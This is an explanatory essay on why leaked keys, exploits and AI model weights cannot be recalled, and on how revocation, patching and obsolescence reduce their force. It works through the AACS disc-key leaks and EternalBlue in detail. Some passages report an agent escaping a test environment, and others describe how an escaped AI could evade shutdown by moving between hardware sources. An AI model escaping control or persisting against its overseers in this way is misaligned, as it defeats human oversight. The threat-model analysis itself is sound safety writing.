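# Key revocation, patching and obsolescence as substitutes for recalling leaked files and escaped AI

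## How a leak can lose its force while copies remain

A digital leak happens when a file, key or program spreads beyond the people its owner meant to have it. Recall, which means recovering or deleting every copy, almost never works once a leak has reached more than a handful of machines. But somebody can often reduce the leak's force, meaning what the holder of a copy can still do with it. That force can fall close to zero while thousands of copies remain on hard drives. This matters for AI because a trained model is a file that anyone can copy, and because an AI system might one day run from such a copy with nobody in charge of it.

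A leak can lose its force the way a stolen house key does. The thief may have made ten copies, and the owner has no hope of finding them all, so she has the lock changed. The copies are intact but no longer open the door, because their usefulness depended on a lock that the thief did not control.

### Why recall fails

Copying costs almost nothing. An encryption key is a secret number that software uses to scramble or unscramble data, and a typical one takes up sixteen bytes, short enough to read out over the telephone. Model weights are the learned numbers that determine an AI model's output, and with suitable software and hardware they are enough to run it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are far bigger than a key, but copying them takes only a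 drive and some hours of transfer. Each copy is exact, so it can be copied again without loss.

A holder can confirm in minutes that a copy matches the original by comparing short digital fingerprints that software computes from each, but no comparable check can show that no further copy exists. Cryptographers have studied this as the problem of proving deletion. *Proving Erasure* (2019) considers a user who orders a server to erase stored data. Even if the server has erased everything, it has no ordinary way to prove that it kept no secret backup, because copying classical (non-quantum) information leaves nothing for the user to detect.

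*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) explains the difficulty of recalling an encrypted file by comparing it to a locked safe. Suppose someone locks a document in a safe, gives the safe to Bob and keeps the key. If Bob returns the safe, he has given up the document for good, even if the key later becomes public. But Bob can copy an encrypted file before he returns it, so the return proves nothing. The paper's solution uses quantum information, which in general can't be copied. The sender encodes the data in quantum states, and the recipient can later produce a string of ordinary data proving that he has given up any chance of reading them. Cryptographers are still working on such schemes. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) addresses their inefficiency, and starts from the same premise that classical information can be copied any number of times. The sender has to put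 the data into quantum form before handing them over, so the method can't be used on a key or a set of weights that has already leaked as an ordinary file.

Partial recall can still do some good. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, but Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the model down. That puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users, though motivated users can find a copy on another host or on somebody's own drive. Takedowns therefore reduce the number of people who have the model, but the determined users who remain are the most worrying. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI and its regulation, users can also get past a model's built-in safeguards by training it further or by jailbreaking it, which means writing prompts that defeat the safeguards.

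### Three substitutes for recall

Revocation means getting whoever checks a key, certificate or account to stop accepting it, without touching the copies. A certificate is a digital document vouching that a key belongs to a person or organisation. The checker might be a website, a bank or a disc player. Changing the lock on the house was a revocation, and so was the response to the leak of keys for AACS, the copy protection on high-definition film discs.

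The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *revocation* separately for certificates and keys. For certificates, revocation permanently ends the link between a certificate and an identity "from a specified time forward". For keys, it means making a notice available to the affected parties that they should take a key out of use before its planned life ends. So revocation doesn't undo what the holder did with the key before it took effect. It also works only if the systems that check the key receive the notice and act on it. A system that is offline, or whose owner ignores the notice, goes on accepting the old key.

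Patching changes software so that a known attack on it no longer works. Suppose the burglar has no key but knows that a knife can open the latch on the back window. A new front lock won't prevent that, so the owner has to replace the latch. In software, the weak latch is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker into a system, and the knife trick is an exploit, the code or procedure that uses the flaw. A famous example is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that leaked in 2017. Patching doesn't change the exploit itself, and the defender doesn't need to know who has it.

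Writing the corrected code is only part of patching. NIST's *patch management* entry lists notification, identification, deployment, installation and verification, and most of that work falls to the people who run the software rather than the company that wrote it. They sometimes have good reasons to wait. Victoria Pillitteri, a computer scientist at NIST who led an update of its guidance, spoke of minimising the risk that a patch will have unintended consequences, and a hospital or a factory may prefer a known flaw to an untested fix. There is also no patch to install for a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, until somebody tells the maker or discovers the flaw independently.

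Patching the leaked file or model itself, by contrast, is usually useless. A company that hosts a closed model keeps the weights to itself and can roll out a fix to every user at once. Users of an open-weight model can keep the old version if they prefer it, and Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer can't guarantee they will adopt an update.

Obsolescence is the loss of usefulness that comes when something better becomes available. The house key comparison doesn't fit here, since a key that opens the door works just as well after somebody cuts a nicer one. Obsolescence applies when people choose among tools, as they did after the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023 and other models followed. The old file still does everything it did on the first day, but people use something better instead.

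The standard term here is marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the extent to which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If a free and better model can already do the same harmful job, one more copy of an older model adds little. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in marginal risk from successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk, even if each looked acceptable at the time. A leaked model's marginal risk can shrink to nothing because the public alternatives have become more dangerous than the leak ever was. The leak has then lost force only relative to those alternatives, which is much less reassuring than revoking a leaked key.

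### Four questions for any leak

Whether a leak can lose its force in one of these ways depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What does the leaked thing need from outside itself?
2. Who controls that?
3. How fast can they change it?
4. What stays in force afterwards?

Leaked items depend on different things to remain useful. A password needs a service that accepts it. An exploit needs a computer still running the flawed software. Model weights need hardware to run on, but no permission from the developer. A decryption key needs encrypted data, and if the holder already has a copy of that data, revoking the key won't prevent decryption because no service has to approve its use.

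Control over these remedies is often divided. A tenant who loses a key may have to ask the landlord for a new lock. A software company writes the patch, but millions of owners decide whether to install it. It is hard to name anyone who controls obsolescence, because many developers release better models for their own reasons, and the victim of a leak can't have one released on demand.

Whether a patch or key revocation is fast enough depends on how soon the leak could cause harm. A week is quick for replacing every lock in an apartment block, but too slow if the burglar comes tonight. Speed also depends on whether it is measured to a patch's release or to its installation. The last vulnerable machine may install a patch years after the company issues it, and until then attackers can exploit any machine that remains unpatched.

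A new lock doesn't bring back stolen jewellery, or protect a holiday cottage that the old key also opens. Likewise, revoking a leaked digital key doesn't help with secrets that someone has already read, and a patch doesn't protect machines that nobody maintains. A copy can even gain force over time, when obsolescence helps whoever holds it. *Proving Erasure* points out that an adversary can store an encrypted message until its encryption becomes obsolete, and then read it.

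### Files that wait and programs that act

A leaked key, exploit or file of weights does nothing until someone uses it. Its holders may well respond to countermeasures. For example, a criminal group can try to rewrite an exploit that stops working. But that response depends on people, who run short of time, get arrested or find an easier tool.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes an early one. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at MIT. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Nobody was steering it, but it could use only the methods Morris had written into it. A worm of that kind cannot infect a computer on which someone has closed every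 security hole it was written to exploit.

An AI agent has more room to respond. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, adapt along the way and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. A harness, the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions, helps turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues call much the same thing scaffolding. The computer scientist Cal Newport, for example, describes the system that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 as a new OpenAI model combined with a coding harness. A model's weights are a passive file while they sit on a drive, but loaded onto suitable hardware and wrapped in a harness, they become an agent that can look for another flaw if a patch defeats the exploit it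 was using. Azhar makes a similar contrast with Morris's worm, saying that today's models can search and recombine what humanity knows about networks and software, and act on it with something like discretion.

From here on, "escaped AI" means an AI system running from its own copy of its weights, on hardware its developer does not control, with nobody authorised in charge of it. This excludes an agent that depends on the developer's servers for every step, because it has no copy of its own and the developer can stop it by switching off the service. It also excludes an AI running unsupervised inside its developer's data centre, because the developer still controls the hardware. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* treats that as a rogue deployment too, but distinguishes it from cases where the model gets out of the data centre and runs elsewhere. Open-weight models that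 people download and run at home are also excluded, because those people are entitled to run them and can turn them off.

The press uses "escape" more loosely. In July 2026 Scientific American reported that an agent powered by OpenAI models had "escaped a test environment" on its way into Hugging Face's systems. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) uses that incident as his running example to distinguish breaking into a system, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration from the inside. Breaking in and breaking out have both happened, but full escape was still hypothetical when he wrote in October 2026. Any claim about how to deal with one must therefore be inferred from other cases.

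That inference is limited because all four questions get harder when the leaked thing can respond. What a leaked key needs in order to work is fixed on the day it leaks, so a defender can list those things and deal with each in turn. An escaped AI needs hardware, electricity and usually a network connection, but not necessarily any particular computer or supplier, so it may respond to the loss of one source by moving to another. The people who control what it needs may then change from week to week, and the defender has to close off sources faster than the AI finds new ones. Obsolescence changes the most, because an old file loses its force when people stop choosing it, while an escaped AI that keeps itself running does not need anyone to choose it.

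## The AACS disc keys: revocation that protected only future discs

When the keys to high-definition film discs began to leak in the winter of 2006–07, the licensing body that had issued them, AACS LA, already had a way to revoke them. The two rival disc formats, Blu-ray and HD DVD, shared a copy protection system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Introduction and Common Cryptographic Elements Book* (2012) lists the revocation of individual compromised devices among its design criteria. The older protection on DVDs gave every player of a given model the same keys (Independent Security Evaluators, *Content Protection for Optical Media*, 2005), so one player could not be revoked without revoking the whole model.

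AACS therefore tested revocation under favourable conditions, since one body controlled the keys and there was a plan for leaks. Even so, a program that could copy the first discs revoking the leaked keys was available five days before those discs were due in shops. Ed Felten and J. Alex Halderman, computer scientists at Princeton University, had expected this kind of trouble and explained why in Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a series of blog posts written as the system was first failing.

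### From device keys to film

A disc player may never go online. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001), the paper from which AACS took its method, covers such devices, which must work from the keys installed at the factory and the data on the inserted disc. A revocation can therefore reach such a player only on a disc.

To open a disc, a player goes through six steps.

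1. It starts with a set of secret device keys, which AACS LA supplied for it at manufacture.
2. It reads the disc's media key block. This is a list of entries, each containing the same secret number, the media key, encrypted for a different group of players. The player looks for a group to which it belongs.
3. From its device keys it computes the processing key for that group.
4. It uses the processing key to decrypt the entry, which yields the media key.
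5. It combines the media key with other information from the disc, including a number called the Volume ID, to unlock the title key.
6. It uses the title key to decrypt the film.

Every player that can open the disc derives the same media key. A revoked player fails at the second step because the disc has no entry for any group that includes it.

Halderman compared how useful each type of key is to an attacker. A title key decrypts one film. A player's device keys decrypt every disc the player can play, including discs the attacker has never seen. A processing key decrypts any disc with an entry for the right group, so its usefulness depends on how many discs use that group.

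AACS LA can't make an old disc reject any of these keys. It can only change the media key block on future discs. A player therefore needs permission for each new release, much like the proposed AI chips that would stop working unless someone renewed their licence.

### Shutting out one player in eight

The subset-difference method of Naor and colleagues revokes players using a list whose length depends on how many players the issuer has revoked, rather than how many exist. A simpler scheme would give every player its own key and list the media key once for each player that hasn't been revoked, encrypted with that player's key. AACS has room for about two billion players, so at sixteen bytes an entry, that list would take up some 34 gigabytes, more than a single-layer Blu-ray disc can hold.

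Suppose there are only eight players, and AACS LA wants to revoke player 3. It arranges them as the leaves of a tree:

```
                  1–8
              /         \
          1–4             5–8
         /    \          /    \
      1–2     3–4     5–6     7–8
      / \     / \     / \     / \
     1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

Every point in the tree has a secret number called a label. A one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, turns a point's label into the labels of the two points below it. Anyone with the label for 1–4 can compute the labels for 1–2 and 3–4, and from those the labels for players 1, 2, 3 and 4, but cannot feasibly compute the labels of points higher in the tree. The same function turns each label into a processing key.

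Player 3 gets the labels of the points that branch directly off the path from the top of the tree down to itself, namely 5–8, 1–2 and 4. It doesn't get its own label or the label of any point above it, so it can compute the label of every player except itself. The other seven players get their labels by the same rule.

AACS LA can now revoke player 3 with a single entry. It encrypts the media key with the processing key derived from player 3's label. Every player except player 3 can compute that processing key.

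| Player | Labels it stores | How it reaches the label of player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3–4, 5–8 | One step down from 3–4 |
| 2 | 1, 3–4, 5–8 | One step down from 3–4 |
| 3 | 4, 1–2, 5–8 | It can't |
| 4 | 3, 1–2, 5–8 | It already has it |
| 5 to 8 | 1–4, and two from their own half | Two steps down from 1–4 |

Revoking two players can take more work. If players 1 and 3 must both be revoked, neither of their labels is safe to use, because player 1 can compute player 3's label and vice versa. AACS LA instead writes three entries, for players 5 to 8, player 2 and player 4. Each group is a branch of the tree with a smaller branch removed, hence the name "subset difference". Player 4's group, for example, is the branch containing players 3 and 4, with player 3 removed.

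Each smaller tree inside the big one needs its own independent set of labels. Otherwise a player elsewhere in the tree could compute a key meant for one pair. A player in the eight-player system therefore stores seven values: three labels for the whole tree, two for its half, one for its pair, and a key used when nobody has been revoked.

Naor and colleagues calculated that in a system of N players, each player must store ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 keys. Revoking r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, and took about 1.25r on average in their simulations. AACS LA gives a similar average of 1.28 entries per revoked player. Naor and colleagues also calculated that a three-megabyte block, the space set aside on DVD Audio discs, could revoke up to 250,000 devices. The method then used for those discs could revoke about 10,000.

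AACS uses a tree with 31 levels but applies the method only to the lowest 22, which divides the players into 512 separate trees of about four million each. A reader of Felten's blog worked out that a player then needs 253 device keys, or about four kilobytes. However, a disc needs at least one entry for every tree, so even if AACS LA has revoked nobody, its list starts at 512 entries, which take up only about eight kilobytes of encrypted keys.

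### Why one key opened every disc

AACS LA's scheme works by excluding at least one player, but there were none to revoke when the first discs were made. The cryptographer Hal Finney explained (Finney (2007), in *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'*) that AACS therefore set aside one dummy leaf in each tree, which belonged to no real player, and treated it as revoked from the start. Every real player in the tree could then compute the processing key that excluded the dummy.

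AACS LA used the same dummies on every disc. Felten found that all existing discs seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, and that each player could compute exactly one of them. Anyone who extracted that key from a player had a key to every disc on the market. Finney thought only one of the 512 trees was in use at that point, which would mean that every player in the world used the same processing key.

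According to Felten, this was avoidable. AACS LA could have used different sets of processing keys on different discs, since the tree offers many ways to divide up the same players. An attacker would then have had to extract and publish many keys, and each one would have narrowed down which player the keys came from. Felten couldn't explain why AACS LA had designed this feature and then not used it. One of his readers suggested that the disc producers hadn't yet worked out organisational questions such as who would do the tracing and who would act on the result, which seems more likely than a deliberate strategy.

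### From the first title keys to the first revocation

Cracks for individual discs began to appear in December 2006. A program called BackupHDDVD could decrypt a film if the user supplied the title key, but it could not find the key itself. By 12 January 2007, members of Doom9, an online forum about video copying, were posting keys for various films. Within days, websites claimed to have keys for about fifty discs, or roughly a third of the HD DVDs on sale at Amazon. The keys came mainly from WinDVD, a program for playing discs on a PC, which left the title key in the computer's memory after playing a disc. Felten considered this mistake common and harder to avoid than it sounds.

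These attacks were a nuisance because somebody needed a copy of each disc to get its key. On 11 February, a Doom9 member with the pseudonym Arnezami extracted the processing key that worked on all the discs. A user still needed each disc's Volume ID, which ordinary users had no easy way to read. Hackers found the IDs by monitoring the data sent over the cable between a disc drive and a computer, and people put databases of them online.

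On 6 April, AACS LA announced that it would revoke the keys of the affected software and that the makers would issue free updates with new ones. Corel, which owned WinDVD, warned users that they would no longer be able to play high-definition discs unless they installed the update. Michael Ayers, who chaired AACS LA, told reporters that "we fully expect there will be future attempts", according to Fox News, and that his organisation could respond to them by replacing keys in the same way. Stand-alone players were not affected.

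Meanwhile, AACS LA also tried recall. It sent letters to websites that had published Arnezami's key, claiming that the key was a circumvention tool under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that bans tools for defeating copy protection. The key had been on a few sites for months, but the letters led thousands of people to repost it. *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (Felten, 1 May 2007) and the posts that followed describe what happened at Digg, a site where users recommended web pages to one another. Digg complied with a letter and began removing links to the key. Its users then submitted links faster than the staff could delete them, until the links filled the front page. That night Digg gave in, and its founder posted the key himself.

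Felten's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* attributes the revolt to dislike of censorship and the oddity of a company claiming to own a number. He also thought the letters were pointless from the start, because if AACS LA couldn't achieve its aim of stopping people from sharing copied films, which are enormous files, it had no hope of stopping them from sharing one short number. Finney thought the legal campaign was out of proportion for a key that would soon be useless on new releases, and guessed that its real purpose was to discourage people from publishing the next key.

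The first discs with the new media key block were due on Tuesday 22 May, a hundred days after Arnezami's discovery. A few customers got them early and confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked on them. But on 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, updated its program AnyDVD to copy the new discs. *Latest AACS revision defeated a week before release* (2007), an Ars Technica story that the computer scientist David Farber sent to his mailing list, reported the break the same day.

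Halderman, in *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, inferred that SlySoft had secretly extracted a key from a different player some time before, then waited to use it until AACS LA had revoked all the publicly known keys. By 23 May, the day after the release date, somebody had posted the new discs' processing key online, as Arnezami had done with the old one.

### Why the response took months

Replacing a key takes a moment, but AACS LA had promised player makers ninety days' notice before revoking their keys, so that they could update their products. Programmers also had to rearrange the rest of the software thoroughly, because otherwise the attackers could have repeated their earlier work step by step. Felten's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) attributes the delay to this work. A reader disagreed, saying that commercial tools made the reworking easy and that the slow part was getting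 studios, software companies and disc factories to act together. Both explanations may be correct. Halderman thought that AACS LA could shorten the notice period, but that mastering and shipping discs would still take at least several weeks.

The attackers had no such constraints. They could start on the next player while AACS LA was still dealing with the last one.

Software players were easier targets for attackers. As far as outsiders could tell, all copies of a program such as WinDVD shared the same device keys, so an attacker who extracted the keys from one copy had them for every copy. AACS LA could revoke those shared keys because users could download a new version. Stand-alone players were meant to have a set of keys each, so that AACS LA could disable one player without affecting the others. Extracting those keys might also mean unsoldering chips. Finney (2007) pointed out in *Was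 a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, that an attacker would lose a machine worth several hundred dollars with every revocation, and wondered who would pay for that.

Independent Security Evaluators had been less optimistic two years earlier. In its report, it assessed and favoured an add-on to AACS, but its objection to AACS alone holds up well. Once an attacker has broken into one player of a given model, breaking into another takes much less effort, so revoking players one at a time achieves little. Revoking the whole model would disable thousands of honest customers' machines, which manufacturers and studios might not be able to afford.

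### Tracing a leak to its player

AACS LA can revoke a player only if it knows which player's keys were extracted. Identifying that player, the "traitor", is called traitor tracing.

In early 2007 no tracing was necessary, because the hackers discussed their work on a public forum and named the programs they were using. A more careful attacker would keep the device keys secret. He could run a website where people upload a disc's header, which includes the media key block, and get the title key in return. Cryptographers call such a site a decryption oracle.

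Halderman described how AACS LA could identify the device keys used by an oracle, a service that takes a disc's header and returns its title key. AACS LA would submit a fake header that only half of all players can decrypt. If the oracle returns a title key, its device keys must come from that half, and otherwise they come from the other half. Each new fake header would halve the remaining set of players, so searching two billion possible players would take about 31 tests.

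This works well on a program like AnyDVD, which AACS LA can buy and test as often as it likes. A website is harder to test because its operator can respond. Halderman's readers suggested that the operator could refuse any header whose list of revocations didn't match a disc already on sale, make strangers wait while he checked, or choose at random among several players' keys. Naor and colleagues proved that their tracing method works, but one reader objected that the proof assumes a decoder that has no memory and can't tell a test from a real request. Halderman agreed that the oracle in his example was a stronger adversary than the one in the paper.

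An attacker who publishes only the decrypted film defeats every tracing method that depends on interacting with the pirate's decoder, as Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu observe in *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts*. AACS has a second mechanism for such cases, called sequence keys. The studio makes, say, eight slightly different versions of a short snippet of the film and encrypts each with a different key. Each player can decrypt only one of the eight. An investigator who finds a pirated copy checks which version it contains and rules out about seven-eighths of all players. Under ideal conditions, eleven snippets would be enough to identify one player among two billion.

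According to *Renewable Traitor Tracing*, the method may detect the guilty players over time, once investigators have recovered enough pirated films. Independent Security Evaluators calculated that it would take four to six films from the same player. An attacker could buy a new player before reaching that number, or combine the keys of several. He could also cut out the snippets used for tracing, and viewers would lose perhaps 10 to 30 seconds of a feature film. As of February 2007, Felten had yet to see a disc that used sequence keys, so none of this had come up in practice.

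### The attacker who holds back

Even a successful trace may not lead to a revocation. Halderman imagined an attacker who has extracted one player's device keys and keeps them secret. Each week the attacker and his friends buy some discs and publish the discs' title keys. AACS LA infiltrates the group, learns which player he is using, and must decide whether to revoke that player's keys.

If AACS LA revokes the keys, the attacker has no more reason to keep them secret and publishes them, so every disc issued up to then can be decrypted permanently. If AACS LA leaves the keys alone, the attacker goes on releasing a few films a week, but the rest of the back catalogue stays protected. AACS LA may therefore prefer to tolerate him. An attacker who understands this will release only as many films as he can without making revocation worthwhile.

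The argument depends on old films being valuable. One reader replied that studios earn most of their money from a film soon after release, so they would sacrifice the back catalogue to protect the next film. The events of 2007 don't settle the matter, because AACS LA never faced that choice. When it decided to revoke, Arnezami's key had already opened every old disc, so the back catalogue had little protection left to sacrifice.

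SlySoft's tactic was simpler, and Halderman expected others to copy it. An attacker extracts keys from several players, uses one and saves the rest. Each revocation takes AACS LA at least ninety days, while the attacker only has to switch to the next key. AACS LA can't revoke the spare keys in advance because it doesn't know which players they came from.

### Would a few protected weeks have been enough?

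The best defence of AACS is that it did not need to protect films permanently. According to Independent Security Evaluators, piracy does the most financial damage in the first few weeks after a film's release. If each new media key block protected films for that long, the studios could still make most of their money even if the protection was always broken eventually.

Felten modeled this by assuming that protection is worth most on the day a disc comes out and that its value then decays exponentially, with L standing for the disc's commercial lifetime. Attackers break into a new player at random, once every C days on average. Each break lets them open every disc released so far, and AACS LA then revokes that player. Felten found that the studios keep about C/(C + L) of what perfect protection would have earned them.

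A simple case in which attackers use every new key immediately gives the same fraction. The chance that a disc is still protected at age t is e^(−t/C), and the value of protecting it at that age is proportional to e^(−t/L). Multiplying the two, summing over all ages and dividing by the total value of perfect protection gives C/(C + L). Felten's attackers are cleverer and hold each new key back until enough discs have come out to make using it worthwhile.

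The result depends heavily on L, the disc's commercial life. Felten guessed that C would be a matter of weeks and L a matter of months. If C is three weeks and L is twelve, the studios keep 20 per cent. One reader noticed that no title in the DVD sales top ten had been there for more than five weeks, and suggested an L of two or three weeks. If both C and L are three weeks, the studios keep half, which might well be worth the trouble. Another reader thought that a disc's commercial life lasted until the film was shown on television.

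The model overstates the protection AACS gave because it assumes that revocation follows promptly once attackers use a key. AACS LA had to wait at least ninety days, and during that time every new disc could be decrypted from the day it went on sale. If attackers cracked another player within those ninety days, they would have the next key before the old one stopped working, and the studios would get no protected weeks, as happened in May 2007.

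The formula is too harsh in another respect, because it assumes that protection loses all its value once a disc is cracked. Ian G (2007), in *Was a mistake made in the design of AACS?*, objected that revenue doesn't usually stop when somebody cracks a system, and gave DVDs as his example. One of Felten's readers made the same point by applying the formula to DVDs. Their protection had been broken for years, so C was zero and the protection should have been worth nothing, yet the studios kept using it. Presumably it still deterred people who weren't willing to look for special software. AACS could deter those people without revocation, so this is a better argument for having copy protection than for changing the keys every few months.

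Later rounds went much the same way at first. In slides for the 2007 Chaos Communication Congress, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that SlySoft was breaking new media key blocks faster than AACS LA could update them. The slides also said that discs contained extra data that PC drives did not or could not read, so device keys from a stand-alone player wouldn't work with an ordinary PC drive. This limited the use of keys leaked from stand-alone players, but attackers could still target software players.

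In 2009, AACS LA introduced a new type of media key block that combined revocation with the tracing function of sequence keys. According to its specification, the older sequence key blocks could respond to a large but finite number of attacks, while the new type had effectively unlimited capacity. The 2012 revision kept the design unchanged. The added capacity lets AACS LA keep revoking players for longer, but it doesn't shorten the months-long delay before each revocation takes effect.

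### Old discs and copied films

All these revocations applied only to discs pressed afterwards. A disc sold in January 2007 still has the same media key block, and Arnezami's processing key still works on it. The same is true of discs that were in warehouses when AACS LA announced its change. The studios could have destroyed that stock and pressed replacements, but they could not reach the discs in people's homes.

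AACS did have one mechanism that could affect old discs. A PC drive is supposed to check a program's identity before sending it the Volume ID. New discs include a list of revoked programs, which the drive stores, and a program on the list then can't use that drive to play any protected disc, old or new. CDRinfo's *AACS Under Attack* reported that AACS LA hoped users would have updated their software before a drive blocked it. But the check took place in a drive that the attacker owned. By April 2007 hackers had altered the internal software of the HD DVD drive for the Xbox 360 so that it sent the Volume ID without checking anything, though the mechanism could still stop an honest customer who had forgotten to update.

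Revocation could do even less about copied films. Once someone has decrypted a film and saved it as an ordinary video file, it plays without a key or a licensed player. AACS LA could use the snippets in such a file to identify the player it came from and stop that player from opening future releases, but the file itself would still play.

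## EternalBlue: a leaked exploit that had a patch before it was used

Microsoft's patch against the Windows exploit EternalBlue could also protect machines already in use, whereas AACS LA's revocations protected only new discs. Microsoft released the patch a month before the exploit leaked, but owners had to install it. Many had not, so attackers were still able to use EternalBlue in two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, both within eleven weeks of the leak.

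### From patch to attack

The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for years. The exploit used a flaw in SMBv1, an old version of the system Windows computers use to share files over a network. According to *MS17-010* (2017), Microsoft's notice for the update that fixed this and other flaws, the worst of them could let an attacker run software on another machine by sending it specially crafted messages. Nobody at the other machine had to open an attachment or click a link, so a worm could use the flaw to spread by itself.

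Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on 14 March 2017. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had told the company about the flaw after learning that someone had stolen its tools, which would explain why the patch came before the leak. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. The WannaCry worm, which used the exploit, appeared on 12 May, 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch. A second worm that used it, NotPetya, appeared on 27 June, 105 days after the patch.

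WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). The office, the UK's public spending watchdog, examined the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England, which suffered badly although it was not a specific target.

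The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts had no reported infection but were still disrupted. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time, and others shared data or systems with an infected trust. Staff at some trusts went back to pen and paper.

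NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,500. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. As far as the authorities know, no NHS organisation reported harm to a patient or paid the ransom. The Department of Health had no figure for the cost when the National Audit Office investigated, but in 2018 it published an estimate of £92 million, most of it for IT work after the attack.

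### Why the patch was not installed

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the March update would have protected them. The popular explanation at the time was old software. About 5% of NHS computers and equipment still ran Windows XP, a version from 2001 that Microsoft had stopped patching. Microsoft produced a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack, so it evidently could have done so earlier and had stopped as a matter of policy.

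NHS Digital, the NHS's national IT body, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the update. But it couldn't order them to comply, and the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected the cyber-security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

Some trusts couldn't have patched certain MRI scanners themselves, because the scanners had Windows XP built in and only the supplier could update it. The National Audit Office heard that these suppliers' support was often poor. A trust could still protect such a scanner by disconnecting it from the network, but would then have to move its images by hand. Trusts that had grown by merging also found it hard to manage the many versions of Windows they had inherited.

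Patching sped up once the danger was obvious. On the day of the attack NHS England told organisations to confirm by midnight that they had installed the update. By Sunday evening 44% of family doctors' practices had the necessary patches, though some may have had them already. Better-managed firewalls, which filter traffic between an organisation and the internet, would have been a quicker defence and would have guarded even unpatched machines against infection.

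### The kill switch

WannaCry stopped locking devices on the first evening because of a kill switch, not a patch. Each copy of the worm began by trying to contact a certain web address, and shut itself down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a young British security researcher, noticed the unregistered address in the code and registered it to track infections. He found out only afterwards that this had activated the kill switch.

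This was luck, since the worm's creators could easily have left the check out. It came too late for many victims. Of the 34 trusts with locked devices, 29 were in two regions covering the north, the Midlands and the east of England, and NHS England thinks this was because the worm reached them earlier in the day.

The kill switch also didn't fix the flaw. A copy of the worm that couldn't reach the address would still run, and anyone could change the check and release a new version, as some people did within days. Between 15 May and mid-September, the NHS found another 92 organisations whose systems were trying to contact the address. Some were probably doing security work, but the National Audit Office thought others might have been infected without harm because Hutchins had already activated the kill switch.

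### NotPetya and the patched machines

NotPetya had no such switch, and it could also infect machines that had Microsoft's patch. It began in Ukraine, where attackers had tampered with an update to M.E.Doc, a widely used accounting program. Companies that followed the usual advice to install updates promptly let the worm into their networks.

Once inside a network, NotPetya used EternalBlue against unpatched machines. It also collected login details from the memory of each infected machine and tried them on others. A patched machine would accept these details because they were genuine. If the worm reached one computer where an administrator had logged in, it could often take over the rest of the network, patched or not. Stopping this requires limiting in advance how many machines each login can access, or revoking the stolen logins, but a worm can spread much faster than anybody can change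 passwords.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya and called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. US officials put the damage at about $10 billion.

### How much patching stops a worm

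A worm can die out even if many machines remain unpatched. Suppose that when every machine is vulnerable, each infected machine infects R others before someone cleans it or switches it off. If only a share v of machines is still vulnerable, each infected machine infects R × v others, because attempts on the rest fail. The outbreak shrinks if R × v is below 1, so v must be below 1/R. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to work out how many people to vaccinate.

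If R is 5, the threshold is one in five, so owners must patch more than 80% of machines. The table shows how 100 infections would develop in the early rounds, before the worm starts to run out of targets.

| Machines still vulnerable | New infections per infected machine | Next two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 500, then 2,500 |
| 40% | 2 | 200, then 400 |
| 20% | 1 | 100, then 100 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 50, then 25 |

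In the last case the worm infects only about 100 more machines before it disappears. With 60% of machines patched, the worm still doubles every round, but raising the share from 80% to 90% turns a persistent outbreak into a brief one. Owners have too little reason to hurry, because part of the benefit of each patch goes to other people's machines.

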